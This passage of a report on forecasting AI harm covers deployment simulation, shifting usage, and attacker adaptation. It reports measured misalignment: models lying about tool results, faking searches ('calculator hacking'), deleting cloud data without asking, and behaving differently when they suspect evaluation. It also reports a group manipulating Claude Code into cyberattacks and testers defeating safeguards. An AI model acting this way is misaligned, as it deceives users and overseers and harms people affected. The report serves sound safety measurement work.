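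Forecasts that use test queries to predict rare failures have the same weakness. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test queries in their password game from a different mix than the later queries, the ordinary model's forecast error rose in nine of ten runs.

### Simulating a deployment before release

A developer about to replace a model can run the new one on conversations people had with the old one, a method OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. In the main study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew user messages at random from the old model's traffic. They cut off each conversation after that message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behavior. The share of replies with each behavior is the forecast for the new model. After release, the developer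 can check the forecast by running the same grader on real traffic.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 behaviors were disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine were forms of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

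#### Predicting which way a rate will move

Over the three changes of model, the rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where the simulation could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92 percent). The existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in seven (54 percent).

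Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content. The tests for that content had found no failures in any of the models, so they predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the tests seven times out of ten. The simulation is probably better, but this is weak evidence for a gap as wide as 92% to 54%.

#### Predicting the rate itself

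A lifetime projection needs the size of the rate as well as its direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
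| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the observed tripling in the rate of lying about tools. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, making the forecast 21 times too low.

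Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, which is that every rate stays the same as under the previous model. The results didn't support this. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before release which behaviors' rates will change that much.

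The previous model's rate is therefore a reasonable starting point for a projection, much as in the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method. A simulation that predicts a large change is a good reason to investigate, but not to replace the old rate automatically.

#### Bad simulation or changed traffic?

A forecast can miss because the simulation is unrealistic or because people use the new model differently. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. The error then splits into two factors:

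forecast / actual = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / actual)

The forecast and the self-replay use the same model and simulator, so the first factor reflects only the change in traffic. The second factor reflects only the difference between the simulator and the real product. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfectly realistic simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed.

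This suggests that ordinary changes in use matter less than one might fear, but the evidence covers only one kind of product over a short time. The old traffic ended on January 31 and the new traffic began on March 12. The study also left out Codex, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through the API (the interface that lets other software call a model). Raising Model M's agent share from 5 to 30 percent multiplies its rate by 4.8, and most of such a shift would have happened outside the study's data. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what models can do.

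#### Variation within one deployment

The team also compared weekly rates for the earlier models. For the median behavior, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, but the largest changes tended to come with a new model. OpenAI was updating system prompts during this period, so changes in use may explain only part of the weekly variation.

This is a problem for any method that treats the rate as constant between updates. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent traffic, which works well for behaviors that occur hundreds of times a week. Model M had only three incidents in the last four weeks, so using only that period would give its analyst fresher data but discard half of the evidence.

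Developers can also monitor for a sudden change and revise the projection when they detect one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a method that uses an automated predictor to help track a model's risk. The method detected abrupt increases in risk quickly, and faster when the predictor was more accurate. With a poor predictor, the basic version could do worse than monitoring without one.

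#### What the simulation can't measure

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Model M causes one incident per 120 million conversations, which is at least 600 times rarer. At this scale, the simulation therefore measures bad replies rather than incidents, though simulating more conversations would help, as would the sampling methods for rare failures.

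The replayed conversations have a clear advantage over conventional tests because models rarely recognize them as tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real traffic, it labeled 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations and 5.4 percent of the real ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 percent of conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, results from conventional tests would be too optimistic.

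#### Agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step depends on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. A judge compared a real and a simulated version of each task and at first mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. After the team gave the simulating model the original results, the code as it stood at the time and other aids, that rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

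OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Both models received the same tasks, so a change in the mix of tasks can't explain the difference. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, but the gap in flagged runs was about as large when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness.

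OpenAI cautions that these rates aren't a direct measure of safety outside the company, because outside users give Codex different tasks. An analyst could reweight the results by type of task, but only for types that OpenAI's staff also give Codex.

#### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders don't have a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat simulation was right 64 percent of the time about which of two models would have the higher rate of a behavior, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

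These conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so the test also shows how the predictions perform when the usage mix is two or three years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found an average error of roughly a factor of three, with 95% of predictions within a factor of about 11.

Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely connected to agents than for the rest. A few rates near zero probably inflate that figure, since the average error across all forms of misalignment was only 3.6. It still makes sense that predictions were worse for these behaviors, because about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and agents barely existed when volunteers contributed those conversations.

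### How use is shifting now

The clearest recent change is from chatting to delegating. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT over the four weeks to June 11, 2026:

| Accounts | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

The share of users among organizations was just above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

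The two columns differ because people who use Codex use it heavily. For individuals, an analyst could put the agent share at under 1 percent or at 16.5 percent, and the choice would greatly change the projection. The weights have to be in the same unit as the rates. Model M's rates are per conversation or task, so the analyst needs the share of tasks, which neither column provides.

The mix can also change much faster than a 40-week projection would allow for. In OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output rose from roughly 20 percent to 75 percent within a month. OpenAI's staff have free access, training and encouragement, so most companies will presumably move more slowly.

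Product names are poor strata because people now use both chatbots and agents for chatting and for taking actions. Johnston and colleagues found that 60 percent of exchanges in Codex and 22 percent in ChatGPT used an outside tool. Strata based on what the model could do, such as send email or delete files, would probably have steadier rates.

Even within a stratum of agent tasks, the tasks can change. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6 percent did. A language model estimated the hours from a small sample of users, so both percentages are rough, but a twelvefold rise is hard to dismiss. With tasks lengthening that fast, Model M's rate of 128 incidents per billion tasks would probably soon be out of date.

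On consumer ChatGPT accounts, by contrast, the share of work-related messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries. For a company with both kinds of customer, exposure to deleted files and to emotional dependence could therefore grow at the same time, in different products.

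Trends in how people use a model may not continue. Anthropic had reported that people on Claude.ai were increasingly handing over whole tasks rather than working through them with the model. In November 2025, the share of conversations in which they did so fell by four percentage points to 45 percent, while Anthropic was also changing the product. Anthropic had earlier put the share at 77 percent among businesses using the API. Anthropic (2026) reports that the ten most common tasks then fell from 24 percent of Claude.ai use in November to 19 percent in February, while coding continued to move to the API, a shift that an analyst tracking only Claude.ai would have missed.

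Outsiders can now get some of the usage shares they need to weight incident rates. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down messages up to September 2026 by topic, age and region, though it excludes business accounts and Codex. Anthropic (2026) publishes monthly figures that separate the API from its chat and Cowork products. Neither data set includes incident rates by type of use, so outsiders can see the mix changing but can't calculate how that affects harm. The best they can do is assume several rates and future mixes, and report how much the total harm varies.

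### When the lifetime ends

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can switch it off. Companies usually announce a retirement date in advance so customers have time to move, and an analyst can end the projection on that date, though the date may change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because many had complained. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, but developers could still use it through the API. Because a model can retire from different products on different dates, the projection needs a separate end date for each product.

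At a steady 120 million conversations a week, keeping Model M for an extra six months would add about 26 incidents if agent tasks make up 5 percent of use, or 124 if they make up 30 percent. In practice, a model's use usually falls long before it is retired, because a successor is released. Judging by the dates of Williams and colleagues' traffic samples, GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 after 14 weeks, and GPT-5.2 followed four weeks later.

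The people who stay with an old model may not be typical. In the first scenario for Model M's use, a successor arrives at the end of week 26, use then halves every four weeks, and the projection falls from 40 incidents to 20. But a business that has built software around Model M can't switch as easily as someone who opens a chat window. If only the chats decline and the agent tasks continue at 6 million a week until week 52, total use falls by almost half, but the projection is 35 incidents. Most of the later incidents then come from a small group of customers who would be hard to see in a graph of total use.

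Retiring a model early prevents fewer incidents than projected because its users switch to other models. If they all moved to a successor that caused six incidents per billion conversations, early retirement would prevent just over a quarter of Model M's remaining incidents. The rest would still happen but count toward the successor's lifetime harm.

#### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model has no retirement date. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can stop distributing the model but can't delete it from their computers. Its lifetime ends when the last person stops using it, and download counts don't show when that happens or how much people use their copies.

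The total then depends on how use declines. If Model M were an open-weight model whose use halved every year after week 12, it would have about 9,000 million further conversations and cause 75 more incidents, half of them after the first year. If use halved every two years, it would cause 150 more. If use instead halved each time the model's age doubled, each doubling would add about eight incidents, and the total would never stop growing. A few months of data aren't enough to distinguish these curves, so the projection should cover a stated period, such as five years, rather than the model's lifetime.

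An update to a hosted model can lower the incident rate for all users the same day, but an update to an open-weight model lowers it only for those who install the new version. A Crow-AMSAA fit to a hosted model's incidents therefore shouldn't be used to project improvement in an open-weight model.

With open weights, the developer also has to decide earlier. It can withdraw a hosted model after seeing the first incidents, but it has to compare the projected harm of open weights with their benefits before release, when there are no incidents to project from. Hosting the model for a few months first would provide some incidents, but the developer's filters would be running then, and people with their own copies can leave them off.

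## Allowing for attackers who adapt

Accidental harms such as wrong drug doses grow roughly in line with the kind of use that causes them, so an analyst who forecasts that use well can forecast the harm. Deliberate misuse, however, depends on what attackers choose to do. They pick the most rewarding targets, drop methods that fail, copy ones that work, and switch to another account or model when a developer blocks them. These changes in methods and effort are called adversarial adaptation.

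A very small share of use can therefore do a lot of harm. In November 2025, as Mengesha and colleagues recount, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code into attacking financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies with minimal human involvement. An analyst who tracked only Claude's total use would probably not have noticed the campaign.

The incident rate per conversation can also stay flat for months and then jump. Suppose that all of Model M's incidents are frauds, that criminals make 200 attempts a week, and that one attempt in 200 succeeds. That is one incident a week, which matches Model M's constant rate at 120 million conversations a week. In week 20, somebody posts a method that works half the time. Incidents jump to 100 a week, although the model, its total use and the number of attempts haven't changed. Nobody could have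 predicted this jump from the incidents in the first 12 weeks. If the developer takes one week to block the method, that week alone brings more than twice the 40 incidents projected for weeks 13 to 52.

### Do the flaws run out?

The closest well-studied case is the discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker get around a program's security. If a program has a limited number of them and its developer fixes each one that people find, the rest should become harder to find. If the same were true of weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards, misuse would decline as the model aged.

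Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), tested this idea on software with a standard reliability model. It assumes that people find flaws at a rate proportional to the number left, so the discovery rate t months after release is

N × b × e^(−bt)

where N is the number of flaws at release and b sets how fast they run out. Rescorla looked at four products in a US government database: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. They had between 39 and 111 recorded vulnerabilities each, and none showed a statistically significant decline. When Rescorla instead grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared in any product, only one of four years showed a clear decline.

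Rescorla also fitted the model to all the flaws at once, which exaggerates the decline because people hadn't had time to find the longer-lived flaws in newer products. Even in this fit, the discovery rate takes about 2.8 years to halve. If Model M's incidents declined at that pace, the projection for weeks 13 to 52 would fall only from 40 to about 36.

#### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) did find a decline. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, and traced each flaw through the source code to find out when it first appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in seven and a half years, 87 were already in the code at the start of the study. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

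The decline was slow. Half of the original flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, and the trend became statistically significant only at the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models, and only one both fitted the data and predicted the next discovery acceptably well. In that model, the discovery rate fell from one flaw every 20 days to one every 42. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had predicted an earlier and faster decline from a smaller data set. That paper now carries a note that the later results should be used instead.

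A falling discovery rate doesn't prove that flaws are running out, because people may have stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for the searchers' effort or skill. Rescorla had the opposite problem, since growing interest in a product could hide a real decline in its remaining flaws.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Known flaws per line of code fell in both products. But the density of flaws in newly written code fluctuated without a clear trend, so much of the improvement came from repairing old code. A company that replaces its AI model every few months may get less of this benefit, because each new model can bring new weaknesses. The most recent releases also look safer than they are, since half of OpenBSD's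 flaws took more than 477 days to fix.

#### Adding the attackers' interest

The Alhazmi-Malaiya model tries to account for changes in attention. Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2005), reason that few people examine a new operating system, that more do as it gains users, and that they lose interest when a successor appears. If Ω is the number of flaws found so far and B is the number that people will ever find, the discovery rate is

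dΩ/dt = A × Ω × (B − Ω)

where A is a constant fitted to the data. The first Ω represents growing attention, and B − Ω represents the shrinking supply of flaws. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped logistic curve,

Ω(t) = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

where C sets the starting point. Discovery is fastest when people have found half of the flaws.

This curve fitted the complete history of Windows 95 well, but it is far less useful early on. While Ω is much smaller than B, the curve is almost exponential and its growth rate depends only on A times B. The first six discoveries can therefore look nearly the same whether people will eventually find 100 flaws in a product or 10,000.

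### How well the models predicted

*Method to Better Predict Software Vulnerabilities* (2006), from Colorado State University, reported three early successes for Alhazmi and Malaiya's logistic model. The model had predicted rapid growth in known vulnerabilities for Windows XP, and the count rose from 88 in January 2005 to 173 by mid-2006. It had predicted very few new ones for Red Hat Linux 6.2, and there were none. For Windows 2000, it had predicted a final total of 294 to 410 when the count was 172, and the count had since reached 250.

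These are weak tests. A prediction of "rapid growth" is hard to get wrong for a popular new product, and the Windows 2000 count was still rising and below the predicted range. The university was also reporting on its own researchers.

Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, ran a more demanding test by checking whether the models could predict. They fitted eight models to the early months of 30 browser releases and compared the forecasts with what happened over the next three, six or 12 months. They pointed out that earlier studies had mostly fitted each model to a product's whole history, which shows only how well it describes the past.

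Two models fitted so badly that Nguyen and Massacci rejected them. In a release's first year, the simplest model, a straight line, forecast best. It assumes that people keep finding flaws at the same rate. The logistic model did best from the 13th month to the 36th. For an AI model as young as Model M, these results favor a constant rate over a more elaborate curve, at least for forecasts of up to a year. But the test covered only the discovery of flaws, and harm also depends on what attackers do with them.

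### Where AI models differ

A software vulnerability is usually a specific mistake in the code that a correct patch removes. A weakness in an AI model's safeguards has no such clear boundary, because a fix for one form of a request can miss others. It is therefore unclear what N or B would count.

Counting security problems is difficult even for ordinary software. Nguyen and Massacci describe a Firefox security problem that has one entry in one database and three in each of two others. For an AI model, one tester might count as a single weakness what another counts as 50, and the fitted curve would depend on whose count was used.

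One flaw can also cause any number of incidents. Alhazmi and Malaiya treat the discovery of flaws and their exploitation as separate processes, and model only discovery. Rescorla cites work on exploitation by Browne and colleagues, who found that the total number of attacks using a known flaw grew roughly as the square root of the time since its disclosure. This is the Crow-AMSAA curve with a β of 0.5. If a flaw led to 100 attacks in the first week after disclosure, it would lead to about 200 in total after four weeks and 400 after 16. Attacks also became much more common once somebody released a tool that automated them.

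Rescorla argued that publishing a flaw along with its patch may do more harm than good, because many users are slow to install patches and others might never have found the flaw. The developer of a hosted AI model avoids most of that harm because it can fix the model for everyone without announcing the flaw, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

The time scales also differ. A decline that takes six years to confirm is of little use for a model that its developer will retire after one year.

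### When one incident leads to another

Vulnerability discovery models predict how often attackers find something new. Once they have found it, others can copy them, and a successful fraud may lead to several more. Seismologists have the same problem with earthquakes and their aftershocks, and they use a self-exciting process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more:

λ(t) = μ + η × Σ g(t − tᵢ)

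Here λ(t) is the incident rate at time t, and μ is the rate of independent incidents, which would happen anyway. The sum runs over all past incidents, and the curve g describes how soon follow-on incidents arrive. The area under g is 1, so η (eta) is the average number of follow-on incidents that each incident directly causes.

Ten independent incidents directly cause 10η more, those cause another 10η², and so on. If η is below 1, the expected total is

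10 + 10η + 10η² + … = 10 / (1 − η)

| η | Expected total from ten independent incidents | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 35 |

The standard deviations assume that the independent incidents follow a Poisson process with an average of ten and that the number of direct follow-ons also varies by chance. If η is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and incidents can keep multiplying until attackers run out of victims or the developer stops them.

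#### Why six incidents can't determine η

Suppose investigators could tell which of Model M's six incidents were copies, and found that two were. Six incidents directly caused two others, so the estimate of η is 2/6, or 0.33. But a count of two is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, so the 95 percent interval for η runs from 0.04 to 1.2. That interval includes values so low that copying barely matters and values high enough for incidents to multiply without limit.

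If none of the six incidents were copies, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/6 = 0.5, which would still allow copying to double the total. Even these ranges are too low, because imitators have had only a week to copy the incident in week 11.

Analysts also can't usually tell which incidents were copies. The gaps between Model M's incidents shrank from two weeks to one, which either copying or growth in use could explain. The six incidents could all be independent, or the first could have led to the other five, in which case the estimate of η would be 0.83.

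#### What it does to the projection

If η stays constant and copies follow quickly, the expected number of incidents remains about 40, because the six recorded incidents already include any copies. Dividing the existing projection by 1 − η would count those copies twice. Copying does make the projection more uncertain. Even if the analyst knows the average rate exactly, the standard deviation of the count rises from 6.3 without copying to about 13 if η is 0.5 and 32 if it is 0.8.

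The larger danger is a change in η. If η was 0.2 in the first 12 weeks, 32 of the 40 projected incidents are independent. If somebody then releases an easy tool and η rises to 0.8, those 32 would lead to 160 incidents in total. An analyst should also divide the independent rate by 1 − η when it comes from another source, such as a test before release, because test queries don't inspire imitators.

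### How long defenses hold

Developers also adapt by patching weaknesses, adding filters and banning accounts, and in a self-exciting process the speed of these responses matters a great deal. Suppose η is 0.8 and follow-on incidents arrive on average three weeks after the incident that inspired them, with exponentially distributed delays. If the developer completely blocks each method one week after its first use, only 28 percent of the direct follow-ons get through. That lowers η to 0.23, so ten independent incidents lead to about 13 in total instead of 50.

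Few blocks are that complete. Mengesha and colleagues cite Verizon's figures on 793 attackers who Anthropic confirmed were violating its policies between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker had sought Claude's help with about 15 techniques, and the most active with 40 to 50. Blocking one technique would have left most of these attackers with many others. A banned attacker may also open a new account or move to a competitor's model, where the harm no longer counts toward Model M's total.

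The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has published some of the few figures on how long experts take to defeat safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's testers needed about ten minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's. Still, they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they examined.

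An analyst can't convert these times directly into an incident rate. Most attackers are less skilled than the institute's testers and might need weeks or never succeed, and a developer that monitors accounts might ban them first. But seven hours is only one working day, and after one skilled person succeeds, others may be able to copy the method in minutes. The figures are therefore more useful for estimating how soon a determined expert could cause the first incident than for estimating how many would follow.

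Testers can also run out of time or money before they succeed. A result of "no success in 100 hours" puts an upper bound only on those testers' success rate, and attackers may have different skills and far more time.

### Two harms without a trend

To adjust for attackers' effort, an analyst would need to know how many attacks they attempt. Failed attempts mostly go unrecorded, which is the main reason Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify cyberattacks or deepfake investment scams.

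For cyberattacks, the team asked how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches from attacks that used AI. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025, using Verizon's collection of breach reports:

| Confirmed breaches in finance and insurance | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms of all sizes | 927 | 1,300 |
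| Firms known to be large | 117 | 50 |
| Firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |

Breaches rose by 40 percent across the sector but fell by more than half at firms known to be large. The team attributes that fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organizations gave Verizon data. Firms of unknown size account for about 70 percent of the breaches, so even a few large firms among them could reverse the trend.

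The data contain almost no failed attacks on large firms. In the second year, about 96 percent of the recorded security incidents at these firms were breaches, presumably because firms deal with failed attacks themselves and don't report them. No source recorded which attacks used AI, so the team assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now use it. The team abstained from making an estimate because it had neither a reliable count of breaches nor any count of attempts.

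Harm from deepfake scams was probably rising. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. But only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and the FBI had no equivalent figure for 2024. There are also many more victims than complaints. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8 percent of people who lose money to mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, which would mean there are about 20 times as many victims as complaints.

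Security companies reported steep increases in attempts, including a fourfold rise in detected deepfakes between 2023 and 2024. The team thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than harm, which would make the trend Mitigating. But they judged the trend unclassifiable because the reports covered different kinds of attack in different places and years.

Better counts of attempts would help, but misuse still wouldn't be as predictable as car crashes, because attackers adapt. If people learn to recognize a scam and its success rate halves, criminals may send twice as many messages, give up or invent a better scam. The number of attempts and the success rate depend on each other, so an analyst can't safely hold one constant while forecasting the other.

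### Fitted trends or scenarios

An analyst can project misuse by extending the trend in past incidents or by working out what would happen under several assumptions about attackers and defenders. The two approaches can give very different totals.

In the fraud example, Model M has one incident a week normally and 100 a week while a working method is in circulation. Suppose attackers take four, eight or 16 weeks on average to find a new method, and the developer blocks it after an average of either a day or a week. If both times vary exponentially and no method is in circulation at the end of week 12, the expected numbers of incidents are:

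| Average time to find a method | Chance of finding none in the first 12 weeks | Incidents in weeks 13–52 if blocked in a day | If blocked in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5% | 180 | 820 |
| 8 weeks | 22% | 110 | 470 |
| 16 weeks | 47% | 75 | 270 |

The trend-based projection of 40 is right only if nobody finds a working method. A quiet first 12 weeks is weak evidence that nobody will, since it would happen nearly half the time even if attackers found a method every 16 weeks on average. The 95 percent interval of 15 to 87 around the constant-rate projection doesn't account for this possibility either, because it covers only chance variation in a steady process.

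Scenarios can include events that haven't happened yet, and they show the developer what to improve. Here, blocking attackers' methods in a day instead of a week prevents most of the expected incidents. Scenarios can also include a planned change that would make the model more attractive to criminals, such as giving it access to email.

However, the results depend on the assumptions, and no one has measured the figure of 100 incidents a week. An analyst could use 1,000 to produce a frightening total or five to produce a reassuring one. The analyst also has to decide how likely each scenario is. If the scenario with 470 incidents has a 10 percent chance and the steady 40 has a 90 percent chance, the expected number is 83. If the chance of 470 incidents is 30 percent, the expected number is 169. The choice of probabilities therefore affects the estimate more than any refinement of the trend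 could.

Fitted trends require fewer such choices. Two analysts who agree on the data and the method will get the same answer, and they can compare it with new incidents every week. The trend also reflects whatever attackers have learned, even if nobody understands how they learned it. Nguyen and Massacci's browser results suggest that a simple trend can work reasonably well over a few months, as long as attackers' interest doesn't change suddenly.

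To project harm from misuse, an analyst should probably use a trend for the next few weeks and scenarios for the rest of the model's lifetime. The developer can base several assumptions on evidence by paying testers to measure how long safeguards hold and by checking its logs for how long past fixes took. It should also decide in advance what would make it abandon the trend, such as two incidents that use the same new method.

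## From incident counts to total harm

Total harm depends on how severe incidents are as well as how many occur. The basic formula multiplies the number of incidents by their mean severity, which works well when incidents are of similar size. When one incident can do more harm than all the others combined, the mean is hard to estimate and can mislead even when known exactly.

### A random number of random losses

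Actuaries describe a total loss with a compound Poisson model:

H = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here N, the number of incidents, follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. Each X is the severity of one incident, and the model treats severities as independent draws from one distribution. The expected total is m times the mean severity, and the standard deviation is

√(m × E[X²])

where E[X²] is the average of the squared severities. Squaring gives large incidents extra weight, so they add much more to the spread than to the average.

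At a constant rate, Model M should cause 40 incidents in weeks 13 to 52. If each one costs its victims $6,000, the expected total is $240,000 with a standard deviation of $38,000. If half cost $1,000 and half cost $11,000, the expected total is the same and the standard deviation rises to $49,000. Moderate differences in severity therefore have little effect on the projection.

### When the mean stops being useful

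Many kinds of disaster have a heavy tail, meaning that huge losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The simplest model is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is 1, the share of incidents with a loss above x is

x^(−α)

where α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean is α/(α − 1), which is 6 when α is 1.2. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

The reason is how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. At a tail index of 1.2, losses ten times as large are about 16 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds less to the total than the one before. At 0.8, they are only 6.3 times as rare, so each increase adds more and the total grows without limit.

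Real losses are finite, so an analyst can assume that no incident costs more than some cap c. The mean is then

1 + (c^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

At a tail index of 0.8, a cap of one million gives a mean of about 75, and a cap of one billion gives about 312. If Model M's smallest loss is $1,000, the results are:

| | Tail index 1.2 | Tail index 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1,800 | $2,400 |
| Incidents that cost over $1 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 250 |
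| Mean loss, capped at $1 billion | $5,700 | $75,000 |
| Mean loss, capped at $1 trillion | $5,900 | $312,000 |
| Mean loss without a cap | $6,000 | Infinite |

With the heavier tail, the expected harm from 40 incidents is $3 million under the lower cap and $12.5 million under the higher one. No incident in the record helps to choose between the caps, so the analyst's assumption about the worst possible case determines which estimate results.

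The expected total is also a poor guide to what will probably happen. With a tail index of 0.8 and a cap of $1 billion, the expected total is $3 million, but the actual total has an even chance of being below about $440,000 and only about a 7 percent chance of exceeding $3 million. Until one model caused a disaster, a developer that watched many such models would usually conclude that the projections were too high.

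Six incidents can't show which tail Model M has. Suppose they cost $1,100, $1,400, $2,000, $3,000, $6,000 and $20,000. Their average is $5,600, which looks like a sensible estimate of the mean. The standard estimate of the tail index, with losses in thousands of dollars, is

α = 6 / Σ ln(xᵢ) = 6 / 7.01 = 0.86

and its 95 percent interval, which uses the same chi-squared calculation as the Crow-AMSAA growth parameter, runs from 0.31 to 1.66. At the top of that range the mean loss is $2,500, and over much of the rest it depends on the cap. Estimating the index to within 20 percent would take about 96 incidents.

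### Nuclear accidents and data breaches

Heavy tails appear in several fields with long records of losses. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) applied a compound Poisson model to 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946. They measured severity in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million, and used the number of operating reactors as the measure of exposure. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total damage.

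The frequency of nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s and has probably been stable since the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, at two or three a year per 1,000 reactors. The median damage from these accidents also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward. But the tail of the damage distribution became much heavier, with an index between 0.5 and 0.6, so a projection based on the falling count or the falling median would have missed the growing danger of a very large accident. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety systems can suppress small failures but lead to occasional extreme ones. The median may also have fallen partly because operators reported more small accidents.

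#### Disputes over the nuclear fit

Earlier studies of a smaller data set estimated the index at 0.7, or between 0.6 and 0.8. If no accident can cost more than $200 billion, lowering the index from 0.7 to 0.55 raises the mean cost from $1 billion to $2.8 billion. With a cap ten times higher, an index of 0.55 gives a mean of $7.9 billion.

Some nuclear experts reject this kind of fit. They argue that every reactor is different and that the industry redesigns its plants after each major accident, so past accidents don't come from the same process as future ones. Wheatley and colleagues found a change in the damage distribution around 1980, but none between the 1980s and the following 25 years. With only 59 of the larger accidents since 1980, their test could easily have missed a change in the extreme tail.

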